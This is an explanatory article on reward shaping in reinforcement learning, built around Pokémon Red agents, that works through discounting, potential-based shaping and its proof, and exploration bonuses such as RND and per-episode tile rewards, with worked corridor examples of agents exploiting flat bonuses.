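# Reward shaping in long games: rewards for exploration, milestones and final goals

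## Why long games need intermediate rewards

Reward shaping is a technique in reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which a program learns a task by trial and error from numerical rewards. The designer adds rewards for partial progress to the reward for finishing the task. This is especially common in long games, where a program may press buttons tens of thousands of times before it achieves anything the designer cares about, so a reward only at the end gives it almost nothing to learn from. The extra rewards speed up learning, and learning often fails without them. They also change which behavior training reinforces, sometimes in ways the designer did not want.

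### The parts of the problem

Pokémon Red, a 1996 role-playing game for the Game Boy, is a good worked example because researchers have published the exact reward formulas they used to train programs to play it. The player moves a character through towns, forests and caves, catches creatures called Pokémon and uses them to fight battles. The final goal is to defeat the game's Champion.

The program that plays the game is called the *agent*, and at each step it chooses one *action*. In *Pokémon Red via Reinforcement Learning* (Pleines, Addis and colleagues, 2025), the agent chooses among seven buttons: A, B, Start, Up, Down, Left and Right. The software holds the chosen button for 8 frames and releases it for 16, so the agent makes one decision every 24 frames, or about two and a half per second of normal play.

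The *state* is the full condition of the game at a given moment, including where the character stands, which Pokémon it carries, how healthy they are, and how far the story has advanced. The agent sees only some of this. In the set-up of Pleines and colleagues, it receives the last three screens in shrunken greyscale, a small map of the places it has visited, and a list of numbers for the health and levels of its Pokémon and the story events it has completed. It gets no information about the Pokémon's species or the moves they know. The *policy* is the agent's rule for choosing an action from what it observes. Here, the policy is a neural network that outputs a probability for each button.

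After every step the *reward function* gives the agent a number. Training raises the expected *return*, which is the sum of future rewards with the later ones counting for less. If r₀ is the reward now, r₁ the reward one step from now and so on, the return is

G = r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + γ³r₃ + …

where γ, the *discount factor*, is a number between 0 and 1 that multiplies a reward once for every step of delay. The *intended objective*, what the designer actually wants done, appears nowhere in this formula. It affects training only so far as the designer has managed to write it into the reward function.

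Pleines and colleagues trained their agent with proximal policy optimisation (PPO), which Schulman and colleagues introduced in *Proximal Policy Optimization Algorithms* (2017). In a policy-gradient method such as PPO, the agent plays for a while with its current policy. The algorithm then estimates whether the rewards that followed each action were better or worse than expected in that state, and adjusts the network to make better actions more probable and worse ones less probable. PPO also limits each adjustment by removing the incentive to move an action's probability far from its old value in one update.

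### Why one reward at the end fails

Suppose the designer gives the agent a reward of 1 for defeating the Champion and 0 for everything else. A reward function that gives rewards this rarely is *sparse*, while one that gives them at many steps is *dense*. In a long game, the agent learns almost nothing from the sparse version, even though it contains only the intended objective.

An untrained policy presses buttons more or less at random, so it almost never reaches a reward that requires a specific sequence of presses. If a reward lies behind twenty correct presses in a row, a policy choosing randomly among seven buttons gets all twenty right with probability 7⁻²⁰, about one in 80 million billion. Twenty presses take eight seconds of play. The emulator of Pleines and colleagues runs about 392 decisions a second, and at that speed a random player would need, on average, more than six million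 years to hit the sequence once.

Real games are more forgiving than this, because many different sequences of actions lead to the same door and the agent can usually undo a wrong step. But every further action that the agent has to get right still multiplies the waiting time. Salimans and Chen state the general rule in *Learning Montezuma's Revenge from a Single Demonstration* (2018): if the first reward takes N particular actions, a random agent's exploration time grows exponentially with N. Their example is Montezuma's Revenge, an Atari game where the first reward is a key in the first room and random play earns a reward about once in half a million steps. DQN, an influential learning algorithm that explored by occasionally pressing a random button, scored 0 on this game after 200 million frames of training, according to *Exploration in Feature Space for Reinforcement Learning* (2017).

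A policy-gradient method cannot learn from stretches without reward. *A Comprehensive Survey of Reinforcement Learning* (2024) sets out the usual estimator, which multiplies ∇ log π(a|s), the direction that would make an action more probable, by the action's *advantage*, the amount by which it turned out better than expected. When every reward so far has been zero, no action has turned out better than any other, so the updates contain only noise.

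Even if the agent gets lucky and reaches the end once, discounting nearly erases the reward for the early decisions that led there. The *effective horizon*, 1/(1−γ), summarizes how far ahead rewards still carry much weight. At γ = 0.997, the value Pleines and colleagues used, it is about 333 steps, a little over two minutes of play. A reward 333 steps away still counts for about 37% of its size. A reward 10,000 steps away is multiplied by 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰, about 9 × 10⁻¹⁴, so the designer would have to set it at some 11 trillion to give it the weight of a reward of 1 received now. Those 10,000 steps are little more than an hour of play. *The Pokémon Environment*, an account of another project to train an agent on Pokémon Red, estimates that the game takes a new player about 25 hours.

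Pleines and colleagues tried four discount factors before settling on 0.997. The weights below follow from the formula for the return.

| Discount factor γ | Effective horizon (steps) | Weight of a reward 1,000 steps away | Weight of a reward 10,000 steps away |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.99 | 100 | 0.00004 | 2 × 10⁻⁴⁴ |
| 0.997 | 333 | 0.05 | 9 × 10⁻¹⁴ |
| 0.999 | 1,000 | 0.37 | 0.00005 |
| 0.9995 | 2,000 | 0.61 | 0.007 |

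An experiment by Pleines and colleagues shows the effect of the effective horizon. The player starts the game by choosing Charmander, Squirtle or Bulbasaur. Squirtle is the best choice against Brock, the first of the gym leaders (bosses the player must beat to reach the Champion). When the agent was allowed to choose, it consistently took Charmander. The choice gives an immediate reward, and Charmander is the quickest to reach, since Squirtle takes one more button press and Bulbasaur takes two more.

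The arithmetic bears them out. Picking a starter pays at least 2, and a delay of one step costs 0.3% of that, or 0.006. Beating Brock also pays 2, but it comes more than 3,000 steps later, and at that distance the payment is worth less than 0.00025 at the moment of choice. A single button press therefore outweighs the whole reward for beating Brock by a factor of about 25. (The choice of starter also affects smaller battles on the way, so this is only part of the comparison.)

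One remedy is to raise γ, which helps in some settings. OpenAI's agents for the team game Dota 2 also faced games of tens of thousands of steps. In *Dota 2 with Large Scale Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2019), Berner and colleagues found that lengthening the horizon raised the win rate, up to the longest horizons they tried (6 to 12 minutes of game time), though the gains shrank as the horizon grew. They tested this by resuming the training of an already skilled agent, because they did not expect an agent starting from scratch to plan that far ahead.

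Raising γ doesn't solve the main problem for a beginner. Even at γ = 1, with no discounting, an agent that never reaches the Champion has a return of zero whatever it does. A longer horizon also makes the estimates noisier, because it spreads the credit for each reward over more actions, most of which had nothing to do with it. In practice, each policy update also uses a stretch of play of limited length. Pleines and colleagues used 2,048 steps, which worked better for them than 512 or 1,024. A reward beyond the end of a stretch can affect the actions inside it only through the network's prediction of future reward, which is very unreliable early in training.

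### Rewards along the way

The remedy is to reward the agent before it reaches the end of the game. A *shaping reward* is any reward that the designer adds to the one for the final goal to help the agent learn. In long games, designers mostly use shaping rewards for exploration and for reaching milestones.

An *exploration reward* is a shaping reward for reaching places or situations that are new to the agent. Pleines and colleagues give 0.005 for each map coordinate that the agent visits for the first time in an *episode*, one run of the game from its starting point to a reset. A *milestone reward* is a shaping reward for completing a recognised step towards the final goal. They give 2 for every completed event, such as winning a battle against an important trainer or finishing a step in a quest. The *final-goal reward* is the reward for achieving the intended objective, which in Pokémon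 Red would be defeating the Champion. Pleines and colleagues limited the task to roughly the first fifth of the game, so they did not need a separate final-goal reward.

The small rewards work because an untrained agent can find them, and learning to earn them brings the larger ones within reach. Four of the seven buttons move the character, so in open ground even random pressing reaches new tiles within a few steps, and the first updates already favor walking over, say, opening and closing a menu. As the agent walks further, it meets trainers and people with quests, whom random pressing alone would rarely have reached, and it begins to earn the larger rewards.

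Milestone rewards were not enough by themselves in Pokémon Red. When Pleines and colleagues removed the exploration reward but kept the event rewards, the agent reached none of the milestones they tracked. A reward of 2 per event is still too sparse for a policy that can hardly leave town, even though it is denser than a single reward for beating the Champion.

The word "shaping" comes from animal training. Peterson's *The World's First Look at Shaping* recounts how the psychologist B. F. Skinner and two graduate students taught a pigeon to bowl with a small wooden ball in 1943 by rewarding closer and closer approximations to the behaviour they wanted. Skinner first used the term in print in a 1951 article, "How to Teach Animals". In one of its examples, a trainer teaches a dog to lift its head by rewarding it for raising its head above a line on the wall, then picking a higher line and no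 longer rewarding the old height.

Reward shaping in games usually doesn't withdraw the reward for early approximations of the target behavior once the agent has mastered them. The reward function tends to stay fixed throughout training, so the agent keeps earning that reward in every new episode.

### Other ways to make a long task learnable

Reward shaping changes the rewards but not the game. Several related techniques change something else, and designers often combine them with shaping, which makes it harder to tell what produced a result.

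A *curriculum* changes the task by training the agent on easier versions first and moving it to harder ones as it improves. Designers may also simplify a task permanently. Pleines and colleagues, for instance, began most of their runs after an early errand that requires the player to backtrack, because the tasks that follow involve little or no backtracking.

*Demonstrations* are examples of successful play that the agent can imitate. Salimans and Chen instead used one successful run of Montezuma's Revenge to provide starting points, beginning each training episode from a chosen state in the run that was a short way from a reward. The agent then learned by ordinary reinforcement learning on the game's own sparse score. Demonstrations require a person or program that can already do the task.

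In *hierarchical control*, the agent chooses among high-level actions, each of which stands for a whole sequence of button presses. Pleines and colleagues suggest it as a solution to the Charmander problem. If "choose a starter" were one action, all three Pokémon would be the same number of actions away, so the agent would gain nothing by taking the physically nearest one. They add that learning useful high-level actions from scratch remains a significant challenge.

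### Hard to state and hard to learn from

Discussions of reward design often conflate two difficulties that call for different treatment. One is that some goals are hard to state. For example, any formula a designer writes to reward a household robot for keeping a home in good order will leave out something the residents care about, no matter how frequently the robot receives rewards.

The goal of becoming Champion is easy to specify correctly. The emulator gives the designer access to the game's memory, so the designer can check whether the Champion has lost with a few lines of code. But an agent rewarded only for reaching this goal would have to reach it by accident before it could learn anything from the reward.

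Shaping makes rewards less rare, but each intermediate reward is another chance to misstate what the designer wants. A designer who rewards new tiles treats new ground as valuable whether or not it leads towards the Champion. Rewarding events has the same weakness. Pleines and colleagues give a reward of 2 for each event, whether it is optional, like collecting a potion from a bystander, or required to finish the game, like earning a gym badge. These events plainly don't matter equally in Pokémon Red, but the reward may still be good enough to train on, depending on what the agent learns to do to earn it.

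Even many intermediate rewards do not guarantee smooth learning. Patibandla and colleagues (2026), who built a training system for Pokémon Red called PokeRL, note that PPO agents have cleared the game's first two gyms with heavy reward shaping, but that training remains brittle, with agents often repeating actions in loops, opening menus needlessly or wandering aimlessly. These failures do not by themselves show that the added rewards are at fault. An agent can get stuck because a shaping reward encourages it to stay where it is, or because no reward within reach gives it a reason to leave, and the two can look much the same on the screen.

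A theorem guarantees that one form of shaping reward leaves the best policies unchanged, but a flat bonus for each tile or event does not necessarily have that form.

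## When an added reward leaves the best strategy unchanged

The theorem grew out of attempts at shaping that went wrong. In *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, Randløv and Alstrøm (1998) trained an agent to balance a simulated bicycle and ride it to a goal. In their first experiments, they rewarded the agent for driving towards the goal but did not penalise it for driving away. The agent learned to ride in circles, 20 to 50 metres in radius, around its starting point. It collected reward on the part of each lap that headed towards the goal and lost none on the rest. Klassen (2016), in the lecture slides *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes Randløv and Alstrøm's diagnosis: "Such behavior was actually rewarded by the reinforcement function".

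Parr (2024), in *Shaping*, describes a similar failure in a robot soccer player. The designer wants goals, but goals are rare, so the designer adds a reward for getting the ball. The agent then "vibrates" against the ball, touching it again and again, and never tries to score. (Parr blames the bicycle's circling on a reward for balancing, which is not how Randløv and Alstrøm explained it.)

In both cases the agent could go round a loop, end up where it began, and be better off for having done so.

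### Pacing in a corridor

A corridor of five squares, numbered 0 to 4, illustrates the problem. The agent starts on square 0 and the exit is square 4, so finishing takes at least four steps. At each step the agent can go forward, go back or stay put. Reaching the exit gives a reward of 2 and ends the episode, and the discount factor is 0.9. With no shaping, walking straight to the exit gives a return of 2 × 0.9³ ≈ 1.46, and never leaving gives 0.

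Now the designer adds 1 for every step forward and charges nothing for a step back. Walking straight out returns

1 + 0.9 + 0.9² + 0.9³ × (1 + 2) ≈ 4.90

while pacing between squares 0 and 1 for ever returns

1 + 0.9² + 0.9⁴ + … = 1/(1 − 0.81) ≈ 5.26

So the agent earns more by pacing than by finishing the level. The optimal policy under this reward function is to walk to square 3, just short of the exit, and pace there, which earns about 6.16. An observer would see the agent play nearly the whole level correctly and then never exit.

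In this corridor, a bigger final reward would fix the problem, but how big it must be depends heavily on the discount factor. On square 3, the agent can exit for 1 plus the final reward, or turn round and pace for about 4.74, so leaving is better if the final reward is above 3.74. At γ = 0.997, the value Pleines and colleagues used for Pokémon Red, that threshold rises to about 165. Each lap is then worth only 0.6% less than the one before it, so all the future laps together are worth about 166.

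### The theorem and its proof

Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, showed how to add rewards without creating profitable loops. The designer picks a *potential function* Φ, which assigns a number to every state and says how promising that state is. Whenever the agent moves from state s to state s′, the designer adds

F(s, s′) = γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

to the ordinary reward. The theorem states that every policy that is optimal with the added reward is also optimal without it, and the other way round. This property is *policy invariance*, and a shaping reward of this form is *potential-based*. The choice of Φ is free. It can even be badly wrong about which states are promising, and the theorem still holds.

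The proof takes a few lines. Suppose the agent passes through states s₀, s₁, s₂ and so on. The shaping rewards, each discounted for its delay, add up to

[γΦ(s₁) − Φ(s₀)] + γ[γΦ(s₂) − Φ(s₁)] + γ²[γΦ(s₃) − Φ(s₂)] + …

The first bracket contributes +γΦ(s₁) and the second contributes −γΦ(s₁). The second contributes +γ²Φ(s₂) and the third takes it away. Everything cancels like this except the −Φ(s₀) at the front and, after T steps, a single leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) at the back. If Φ is bounded and γ is below 1, the leftover shrinks to nothing as the agent plays on. So

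return with shaping = return without shaping − Φ(s₀)

The agent cannot influence Φ(s₀), because it is already in s₀ when it starts choosing. Shaping therefore changes the return of every policy by the same amount, so the best policy stays the same. This also holds for agents that observe only part of the state, as the Pokémon Red agents do, because the cancellation doesn't depend on what the agent can see.

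Klassen points out that near-optimal policies stay near-optimal, because the identity holds for every policy and not only for the optimal one. If a policy falls 0.3 short of the best possible return with shaping, it falls exactly 0.3 short without it.

Suppose the potential in the corridor is minus the number of steps left. Squares 0 to 4 then have potentials of −4, −3, −2, −1 and 0, and the four forward steps earn shaping rewards of 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 and 1. These rewards are slightly larger overall than the flat bonus, but going back from square 1 to square 0 earns a negative reward of 3 − 0.9 × 4 = −0.6.

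| Behaviour | Shaping rewards, discounted and summed | Return including the exit reward |
|---|---|---|
| Walk straight out | 1.3 + 0.9 × 1.2 + 0.9² × 1.1 + 0.9³ × 1 = 4 | 5.46 |
| Pace between squares 0 and 1 | (1.3 − 0.9 × 0.6)/(1 − 0.81) = 4 | 4 |
| Stay on square 0 | 0.4/(1 − 0.9) = 4 | 4 |

The shaping total is 4 in every row, which is −Φ(s₀). Finishing wins by 1.46, exactly its margin before anyone added anything.

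### Whether any other form is safe

Ng and colleagues also proved a converse, which is easy to overstate. They showed that the potential-based form is *necessary*, in the sense that any other added reward may produce suboptimal policies unless the designer assumes something further about the game. (Multiplying all the rewards by a positive constant is also safe, but that rescales the reward function and adds nothing to it.)

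If a designer chooses a shaping reward without knowing the game's rules or its original rewards, and the shaping reward isn't potential-based, then there is some game in which it changes the optimal policy. Parr's slides give the intuition for γ = 1. The shaping rewards have to add up to zero around every loop, or else an agent could gain reward by going round the loop in one direction or by avoiding the other direction. When they do add up to zero, they behave like differences in height on a hill, where the height is the potential.

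A flat bonus doesn't always change the best strategy. In the corridor with a final reward of 10, the agent can still collect the same flat bonus by pacing, but finishing is optimal. However, the designer has to work out the returns to know this, and nobody can do that for Pokémon Red. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse et al., 2022) later extended the 1999 result by characterising the full set of reward transformations that preserve optimal policies.

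A flat bonus isn't necessarily harmful, but it isn't guaranteed to leave the best strategy unchanged. The designer has to check by hand for loops that let the agent collect the bonus repeatedly. The healing reward in Pokémon Red, discussed later, needs this check.

### Conditions on the guarantee

**Endings.** The proof omits the leftover term γᵀΦ(s_T) because it shrinks to zero as T grows. When an episode ends after finitely many steps, the term remains, and the agent's total reward includes the discounted potential of the final state. The standard fix is to set the potential of every terminal state to zero, so that the last step removes the potential the agent had built up.

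Forgetting to set the potential of an ending state to 0 can make the agent prefer a worse outcome. Suppose the corridor also has a trapdoor that the agent can reach in three steps, which ends the episode and gives no reward. The designer counts steps taken instead of steps left, so squares 0 to 3 have potentials 0, 1, 2 and 3. The designer correctly gives the exit a potential of 0 but leaves the trapdoor's at 3. Falling through the trapdoor now returns 0.9³ × 3 ≈ 2.19, compared with 1.46 for walking out. If the trapdoor's potential were 0, falling through would return 0, as it should.

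Müller and Kudenko (2025) explain in *Improving the Effectiveness of Potential-Based Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning* that adding the same constant to every reward can change the best strategy for the same reason. The constant would leave the best strategy unchanged if episodes never ended, but when they do end, adding it is equivalent to using a constant potential without setting it to zero at the end. In the corridor, adding 1 to every reward makes staying on square 0 forever worth 10, while walking out is worth 4.90.

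**Time limits.** Müller and Kudenko note that the potential also has to be zero when a time limit cuts an episode short. With a discount factor of 0.997, the final potential has almost no effect on decisions made near the start of a 10,000-step episode, since 0.997¹⁰⁰⁰⁰ is practically zero. But a hundred steps before the cut-off, it still has a weight of about 0.74, so unless it is set to zero, the agent has a reason to end the episode in a state with high potential.

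Without discounting (γ = 1), the leftover term never shrinks. Klassen's version of the theorem then requires every policy to eventually reach a final state that has potential zero and from which no more reward is available.

The γ in the shaping formula has to be the same γ the agent uses for its return. Parr observes that practitioners sometimes leave it out and use Φ(s′) − Φ(s) as the added reward. The agent then gains slightly by staying in promising states. For example, with potentials of 0, 1, 2 and 3 on the squares and 0 at the exit, walking to square 3 and staying there returns 2.71 under the undiscounted formula, while walking out returns 1.98.

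**Potentials that change over time.** A designer may want to revise Φ during training, perhaps because better estimates are available. *Useful Policy Invariant Shaping from Arbitrary Advice* (Behboudian, Satsangi and colleagues, 2020) describes an extension by Devlin and Kudenko that makes this possible. The shaping reward becomes γΦₜ₊₁(s′) − Φₜ(s), where the subscripts give the time at which the agent arrived in each state. The potential subtracted when the agent leaves a state must be the same value that was used when it arrived. If the designer revises a state's potential while the agent is in it and subtracts the new value on departure, the terms no longer cancel.

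Wiewiora, Cottrell and Elkan let the potential depend on the action as well as the state, so that it can express advice such as "turn left here". The shaping reward is then γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a). The sum still telescopes, leaving −Φ(s, a), but this term differs between actions, so it can change which action looks best. To recover the original optimal policy, the agent has to add Φ(s, a) back to its value estimates when it chooses an action.

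**Potentials that depend on history.** How promising a position is may depend on what the agent has already done. The usual solution is to include the relevant history in the state, and then the theorem applies as before. Klassen describes an experiment by Ng and colleagues in which the agent crosses a grid and has to collect four numbered flags in order before going to the goal. The state includes the number of flags collected, n, and the potential is −t(5 − n − 0.5)/5, where t is a rough estimate of the number of steps the task takes. The potential rises from −0.9t with no flags to −0.1t with all four. Novelty bonuses depend on history in a much more complicated way, but researchers have built policy-invariant versions of those too.

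### Can any advice become a potential?

Designers often find it easier to say what an agent should do than to assign a number to every state. *Dynamic potential-based advice* was presented as a way to convert any advice, such as "reward moves to the right", into a potential automatically without changing the optimal policy. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the method can in fact change the optimal policy.

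The method learns a potential Φ(s, a) alongside the agent's own value estimates. It treats the advice, with its sign reversed, as a reward and learns to predict the total. Once the predictions are accurate they satisfy, on average,

Φ(s, a) = −advice + γΦ(s′, a′)

and moving the terms around gives γΦ(s′, a′) − Φ(s, a) = advice. The shaping reward has the potential-based form and yet equals the raw advice.

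This is suspicious because the flat bonus in the corridor is also advice ("go forward"), and it changes the optimal policy. If the method ends up giving the agent exactly that bonus, it causes the same problem, whatever its formula. The original proof held that the agent's value estimates are off by the *initial* potential, so starting every potential at zero would make the correction zero. Behboudian and colleagues showed that the estimates are off by the *current* potential, which the method keeps changing and which need not be zero.

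They tested this on a two-by-two grid, with a reward of 1 for reaching the goal and an expert who rewarded every move away from it. Over 50 runs, the agent using the published method failed to settle on the shortest path, and more random exploration didn't help. When the agent used the correct adjustment, adding the current Φ(s, a) back before choosing an action, it found the shortest path despite the bad advice.

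With this adjustment, however, an agent given good expert advice learned more slowly than one given no advice. Positive advice keeps lowering the potential, so the agent adds back a potential lower than the ones that shaped its earlier rewards. This makes the recommended actions look worse than they are.

Behboudian and colleagues proposed *policy invariant explicit shaping*, which leaves the reward function unchanged. The agent learns its values from the original reward only. The advice biases its choice of actions, and this bias fades to zero over a set number of episodes. With good advice, the method sped up learning on a 20 × 20 grid and a pole-balancing task, and on the tiny grid the agent recovered from bad advice. The comparison slightly favors the method because the researchers tuned the fading to the advice. On the tiny grid, the bias lasted 50 episodes for the good expert and 5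 for the bad one. A designer who doesn't know how good the advice is can't make that choice in advance. Still, once the bias is gone, nothing distorts the agent's objective, which the 2015 method couldn't guarantee.

### Shaping as a head start

Wiewiora (2003), in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*, gives perhaps the clearest account of what potential-based shaping does. Many algorithms keep a table of *Q-values*, where Q(s, a) estimates the return from taking action a in state s. In Q-learning, the standard example, the agent moves its estimate after each step part of the way towards the reward it just received plus γ times the best Q-value in the next state.

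Wiewiora compares two such learners. One starts with some table of estimates and receives potential-based shaping rewards. The other receives no shaping, but its table starts with Φ(s) added to every entry for state s. After a move from s to s′ with reward r, the shaped learner's error is

r + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s) + γ max Q(s′, ·) − Q(s, a)

The unshaped learner's error is

r + γ max[Q(s′, ·) + Φ(s′)] − [Q(s, a) + Φ(s)]

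These expressions are equal because Φ(s′) doesn't depend on the action and can be moved outside the maximum. Given identical experience, the two learners therefore make identical updates, and their tables always differ by exactly Φ. That difference is the same for every action in a given state, so it doesn't affect an agent that chooses by comparing actions. Common selection methods, such as taking the action with the highest estimated value and occasionally a random one, work this way, so the two learners behave identically throughout training.

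Potential-based shaping is therefore an initial estimate of how good each state is, supplied through the rewards. Experience eventually corrects a wrong estimate, but the error can still slow learning. Wiewiora points to earlier results on tasks where the agent has to reach a goal as quickly as possible. If its initial estimates are too low, the agent may need time exponential in the number of states and actions to reach the goal for the first time. If they are too high and the environment has no randomness, the time is only polynomial, because every action the agent tries turns out worse than estimated and it moves on to untried ones.

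The exact equivalence holds for algorithms that store their estimates in a table, and Müller and Kudenko note that it fails when the potential changes during training. PPO, which Pleines and colleagues used, stores its estimates in a neural network. The same algebra applies to a single prediction error in PPO, but updating the estimate for one state also changes the estimates for others, so the two learners' estimates would gradually come to differ.

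### What the theorem does not promise

Policy invariance means that the added reward doesn't change which policies are optimal. It doesn't determine how fast an agent will find one, or whether it will find one before training stops.

In principle the ideal potential is V*, the return that an optimal policy would achieve from each state. Müller and Kudenko explain that with this potential, every optimal action earns a shaped reward of exactly zero and every other action earns less, so the agent only has to look one step ahead. A designer who knew V* would not need to train an agent. Even with V* as the potential, learning can fail if the initial Q-values are poorly chosen. Müller and Kudenko tested this on a 25 × 25 grid, varying only the Q-values that agents started with. Agents that started at zero learned quickly, although their performance took longer to settle. Agents that started at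 1 or at −1 had not converged after 100,000 steps. If every estimate starts at 1, every action turns out worse than expected, so the agent has to try them all, perhaps many times. If every estimate starts at −1, almost any action turns out better than expected, so the agent sticks with whichever poor one it tried first.

The size of the potential and its offset (a constant added to all non-terminal states) also matter. The corridor shows how they affect an agent whose estimates all start at zero. Walking straight out remains the best policy under all three potentials below.

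| Potential on squares 0, 1, 2, 3 (exit 0) | First three forward steps earn | Staying on square 0 earns | Staying on square 3 earns | Stepping into the exit earns |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −4, −3, −2, −1 | 1.3, 1.2, 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.1 | 3 |
| 0, 1, 2, 3 | 0.9, 0.8, 0.7 | 0 | −0.3 | −1 |
| 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5 | 0.45, 0.4, 0.35 | 0 | −0.15 | 0.5 |

With the negative potentials, the agent earns a reward for standing still. If it happens to stay on square 0 first, its estimate for staying rises above its estimates for moves it hasn't tried, and it may keep standing there until a random action moves it. Adding 4 to each potential fixes this but makes the agent's first step through the exit look like a mistake, because the agent loses 3 in potential and receives a reward of only 2. Halving the raised potentials removes both problems. This agrees with a bound that Müller and Kudenko derive for cases where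 estimates start at zero and ordinary steps give no reward. In those cases, every potential should lie between zero and the reward for reaching the goal.

They propose choosing the offset so that it cancels any mismatch between the initial estimates and the reward for an ordinary step, which is easier than re-initialising a neural network. The offset can't apply to terminal states, where the potential has to stay at zero, so it can make all endings look good or all endings look bad. They therefore consider it less useful when episodes are short or when it matters which ending the agent reaches.

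They also point out that when the potential varies smoothly, some small steps earn a reward of the wrong sign, whatever the offset. If potentials are positive, a step forward has to raise the potential by more than Φ(s)(1 − γ)/γ to earn a positive reward. At γ = 0.997 and a potential of 100, that is about 0.3, and the agent loses reward for any smaller improvement. If potentials are negative, small steps backwards earn a positive reward.

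The gains on harder problems may be modest. In an experiment with a humanoid robot, *Benchmarking Potential Based Rewards* found that learning was only marginally faster with potential-based rewards than with ordinary shaping rewards, but the potential-based rewards were much less sensitive to how the designer scaled them. That may well matter more than speed to a designer who would otherwise spend weeks adjusting weights.

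Large training systems can also break the cancellation by accident. Bahrpeyma (2026), in *A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, compares twelve families of methods whose added rewards change during training, and asks when the guarantees still hold in modern deep reinforcement learning. A replay buffer, which stores old experience for reuse, may contain rewards based on a potential that the designer has since revised. Reward normalisation, which rescales rewards by their recent spread, may scale an added reward differently from the later deduction meant to cancel it. Bahrpeyma treats the relation between how fast the added reward changes and how stably the agent learns as an open problem.

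No agent gets close to an optimal policy in a game as long as Pokémon Red, so a guarantee about optimal policies is less useful there than it seems. The identity behind the guarantee is more useful: a potential-based reward changes every policy's expected return from the start by the same amount. An agent therefore can't raise that return just by pacing, circling or touching the ball, and any gain in it is an equal gain on the original reward function. If the original reward function doesn't capture what the designer wants, potential-based shaping preserves that mistake too.

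## Rewards for exploration

Novelty is not a property of a state. The same cave is new on the agent's first visit and old on its second, so an exploration reward needs a memory of where the agent has been and a rule for comparing the present situation with that memory. Research papers usually call this reward an *exploration bonus* or an *intrinsic reward*. The designer adds it to the game's own reward with a weight β, so that after each step the agent receives

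r = game's reward + β × exploration reward

The main methods differ in what they remember and how they compare.

### Four measures of novelty

The simplest measure of novelty is a count. Let n(s) be the number of times the agent has been in state s, including the present visit. *Exploration by Random Network Distillation* (Burda, Edwards and colleagues, 2018) gives two reward formulas from earlier work, 1/n(s) and 1/√n(s). Both give a reward of 1 on the first visit, but by the hundredth the rewards are 0.01 and 0.1. The choice matters when an agent keeps returning to one state, because 10,000 visits give a total reward of about 10 under 1/n(s) and about 198 under 1/√n(s).

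Counting visits only works if the agent sees the same states again. Two screens from a game almost always differ in some pixel, so nearly every count would be 1. In 2016, Bellemare and colleagues replaced counts with *pseudo-counts*. Their method uses a statistical model to estimate how common each screen is, then calculates the pseudo-count from how much that estimate changes after one more sighting. A new screen can therefore have a high pseudo-count if it resembles many that the agent has already seen.

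*Curiosity* methods reward the agent for encountering surprising events. A neural network separate from the policy predicts the agent's next observation from its current observation and action. The exploration reward is the squared error of this prediction, usually computed on a short list of screen features rather than on raw pixels. The network keeps training on the agent's experience, so familiar events become predictable and produce smaller rewards.

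Burda and colleagues replaced this prediction task with an artificial one, *random network distillation* (RND). It uses two networks:

1. The *target* network starts with random weights and never changes. It converts each screen x into a list of numbers f(x), which have no meaning.
2. The *predictor* network trains on the screens the agent visits, and learns to output the same numbers as the target.
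3. The exploration reward for a screen is the squared difference between the two outputs, ‖f̂(x) − f(x)‖².

The predictor's error, and therefore the reward, is small on screens like those it has trained on and large on unfamiliar ones. The reward would disappear everywhere if the predictor eventually learned to copy the target perfectly, even on screens it had never seen, so Burda and colleagues tested for this on images of handwritten digits. They trained a predictor mostly on zeros, with a varying number of examples of one other digit. Its error on new images of that digit fell only as the number of examples rose, so the error behaved much like a count of those examples.

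The new-tile reward in Pokémon Red is cruder than any of these. It needs only a list of the coordinates visited so far in the episode, which the program clears at each reset.

### When an area is used up

Counts, curiosity and RND normally measure novelty over all of training, while the tile list measures it within one episode. Once the agent has exhausted an area, the first three therefore give it little reward for returning, while the tile list rewards it again in each new episode. *Beyond Noisy-TVs* (Hou, An and Du, 2025) classifies exploration rewards along similar lines.

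When novelty is measured over all of training, a room that the agent has crossed thousands of times earns it almost no reward in later episodes. This encourages the agent to go to the edge of what it has seen, where reward remains, but it also removes most of the reward along the route there. Suppose a hall leads to two long wings. The agent explores the first half of the left wing, then drifts into the right wing and spends the next million steps there. By the time it has exhausted the right wing, the policy may no longer be able to get through the left one, and the half it already explored offers almost no reward for relearning the way. *First return, then explore* (Ecoffet, Huizinga and colleagues, 2020) calls this problem *detachment*, in which the algorithm loses track of promising places to explore from.

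When novelty is measured per episode, the agent earns the full exploration reward the first time it visits a tile in each episode. Returning to that tile in the same episode earns nothing, so the agent does best to move on. Because the tiles on the way to the frontier are rewarded again in every episode, the policy keeps its ability to get there. The drawback is that the reward never fades across episodes. A tile beside the starting point is worth as much in the ten-thousandth episode as in the first, and as much as a tile in a cave the agent has never entered, so the agent can keep earning a good return by covering only areas that are easy to reach.

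"Episodic" can also mean that the exploration return ends at game over, which is a separate design choice. Burda and colleagues let the return continue. An agent whose return stops at death has a strong reason to avoid a risky jump that might lead to a secret room, even though dying only means replaying the start of the game. When they trained agents on Montezuma's Revenge with only the RND reward, those whose return continued past death found more rooms, up to 21 of the 24 on the first level. They still ended the return from the game's score at game over, because otherwise an agent could collect a reward near the start, die, and repeat this forever.

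### Why the agent needs to see where it has been

An ordinary reward function depends only on the current state, the action and the next state. In *Potential-Based Intrinsic Motivation*, Forbes, Villalobos-Arias and colleagues (2024) point out that almost all exploration rewards depend on much more than this single transition.

A reward for reaching new tiles depends on where the agent has already been, which the current screen may not show. In a Pokémon Red corridor, an agent that presses Up earns 0.005 if the next tile is new and 0 if it walked there ten minutes ago, but the screen, position and button can be identical in both cases. An agent that sees only the screen cannot tell them apart, so the best it can do is predict the average reward. If the next tile is new 40% of the time when the agent is in this position, it predicts 0.002, although the actual reward is always 0.005 or 0. The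 policy also has to give Up the same probability in both cases, even though the right choice differs.

As with the four flags, the solution is to include the history in the observation. A counter was enough for the flags, but a thousand tiles can be visited or unvisited in 2¹⁰⁰⁰ combinations, so the agent of Pleines and colleagues needs its small map of visited places.

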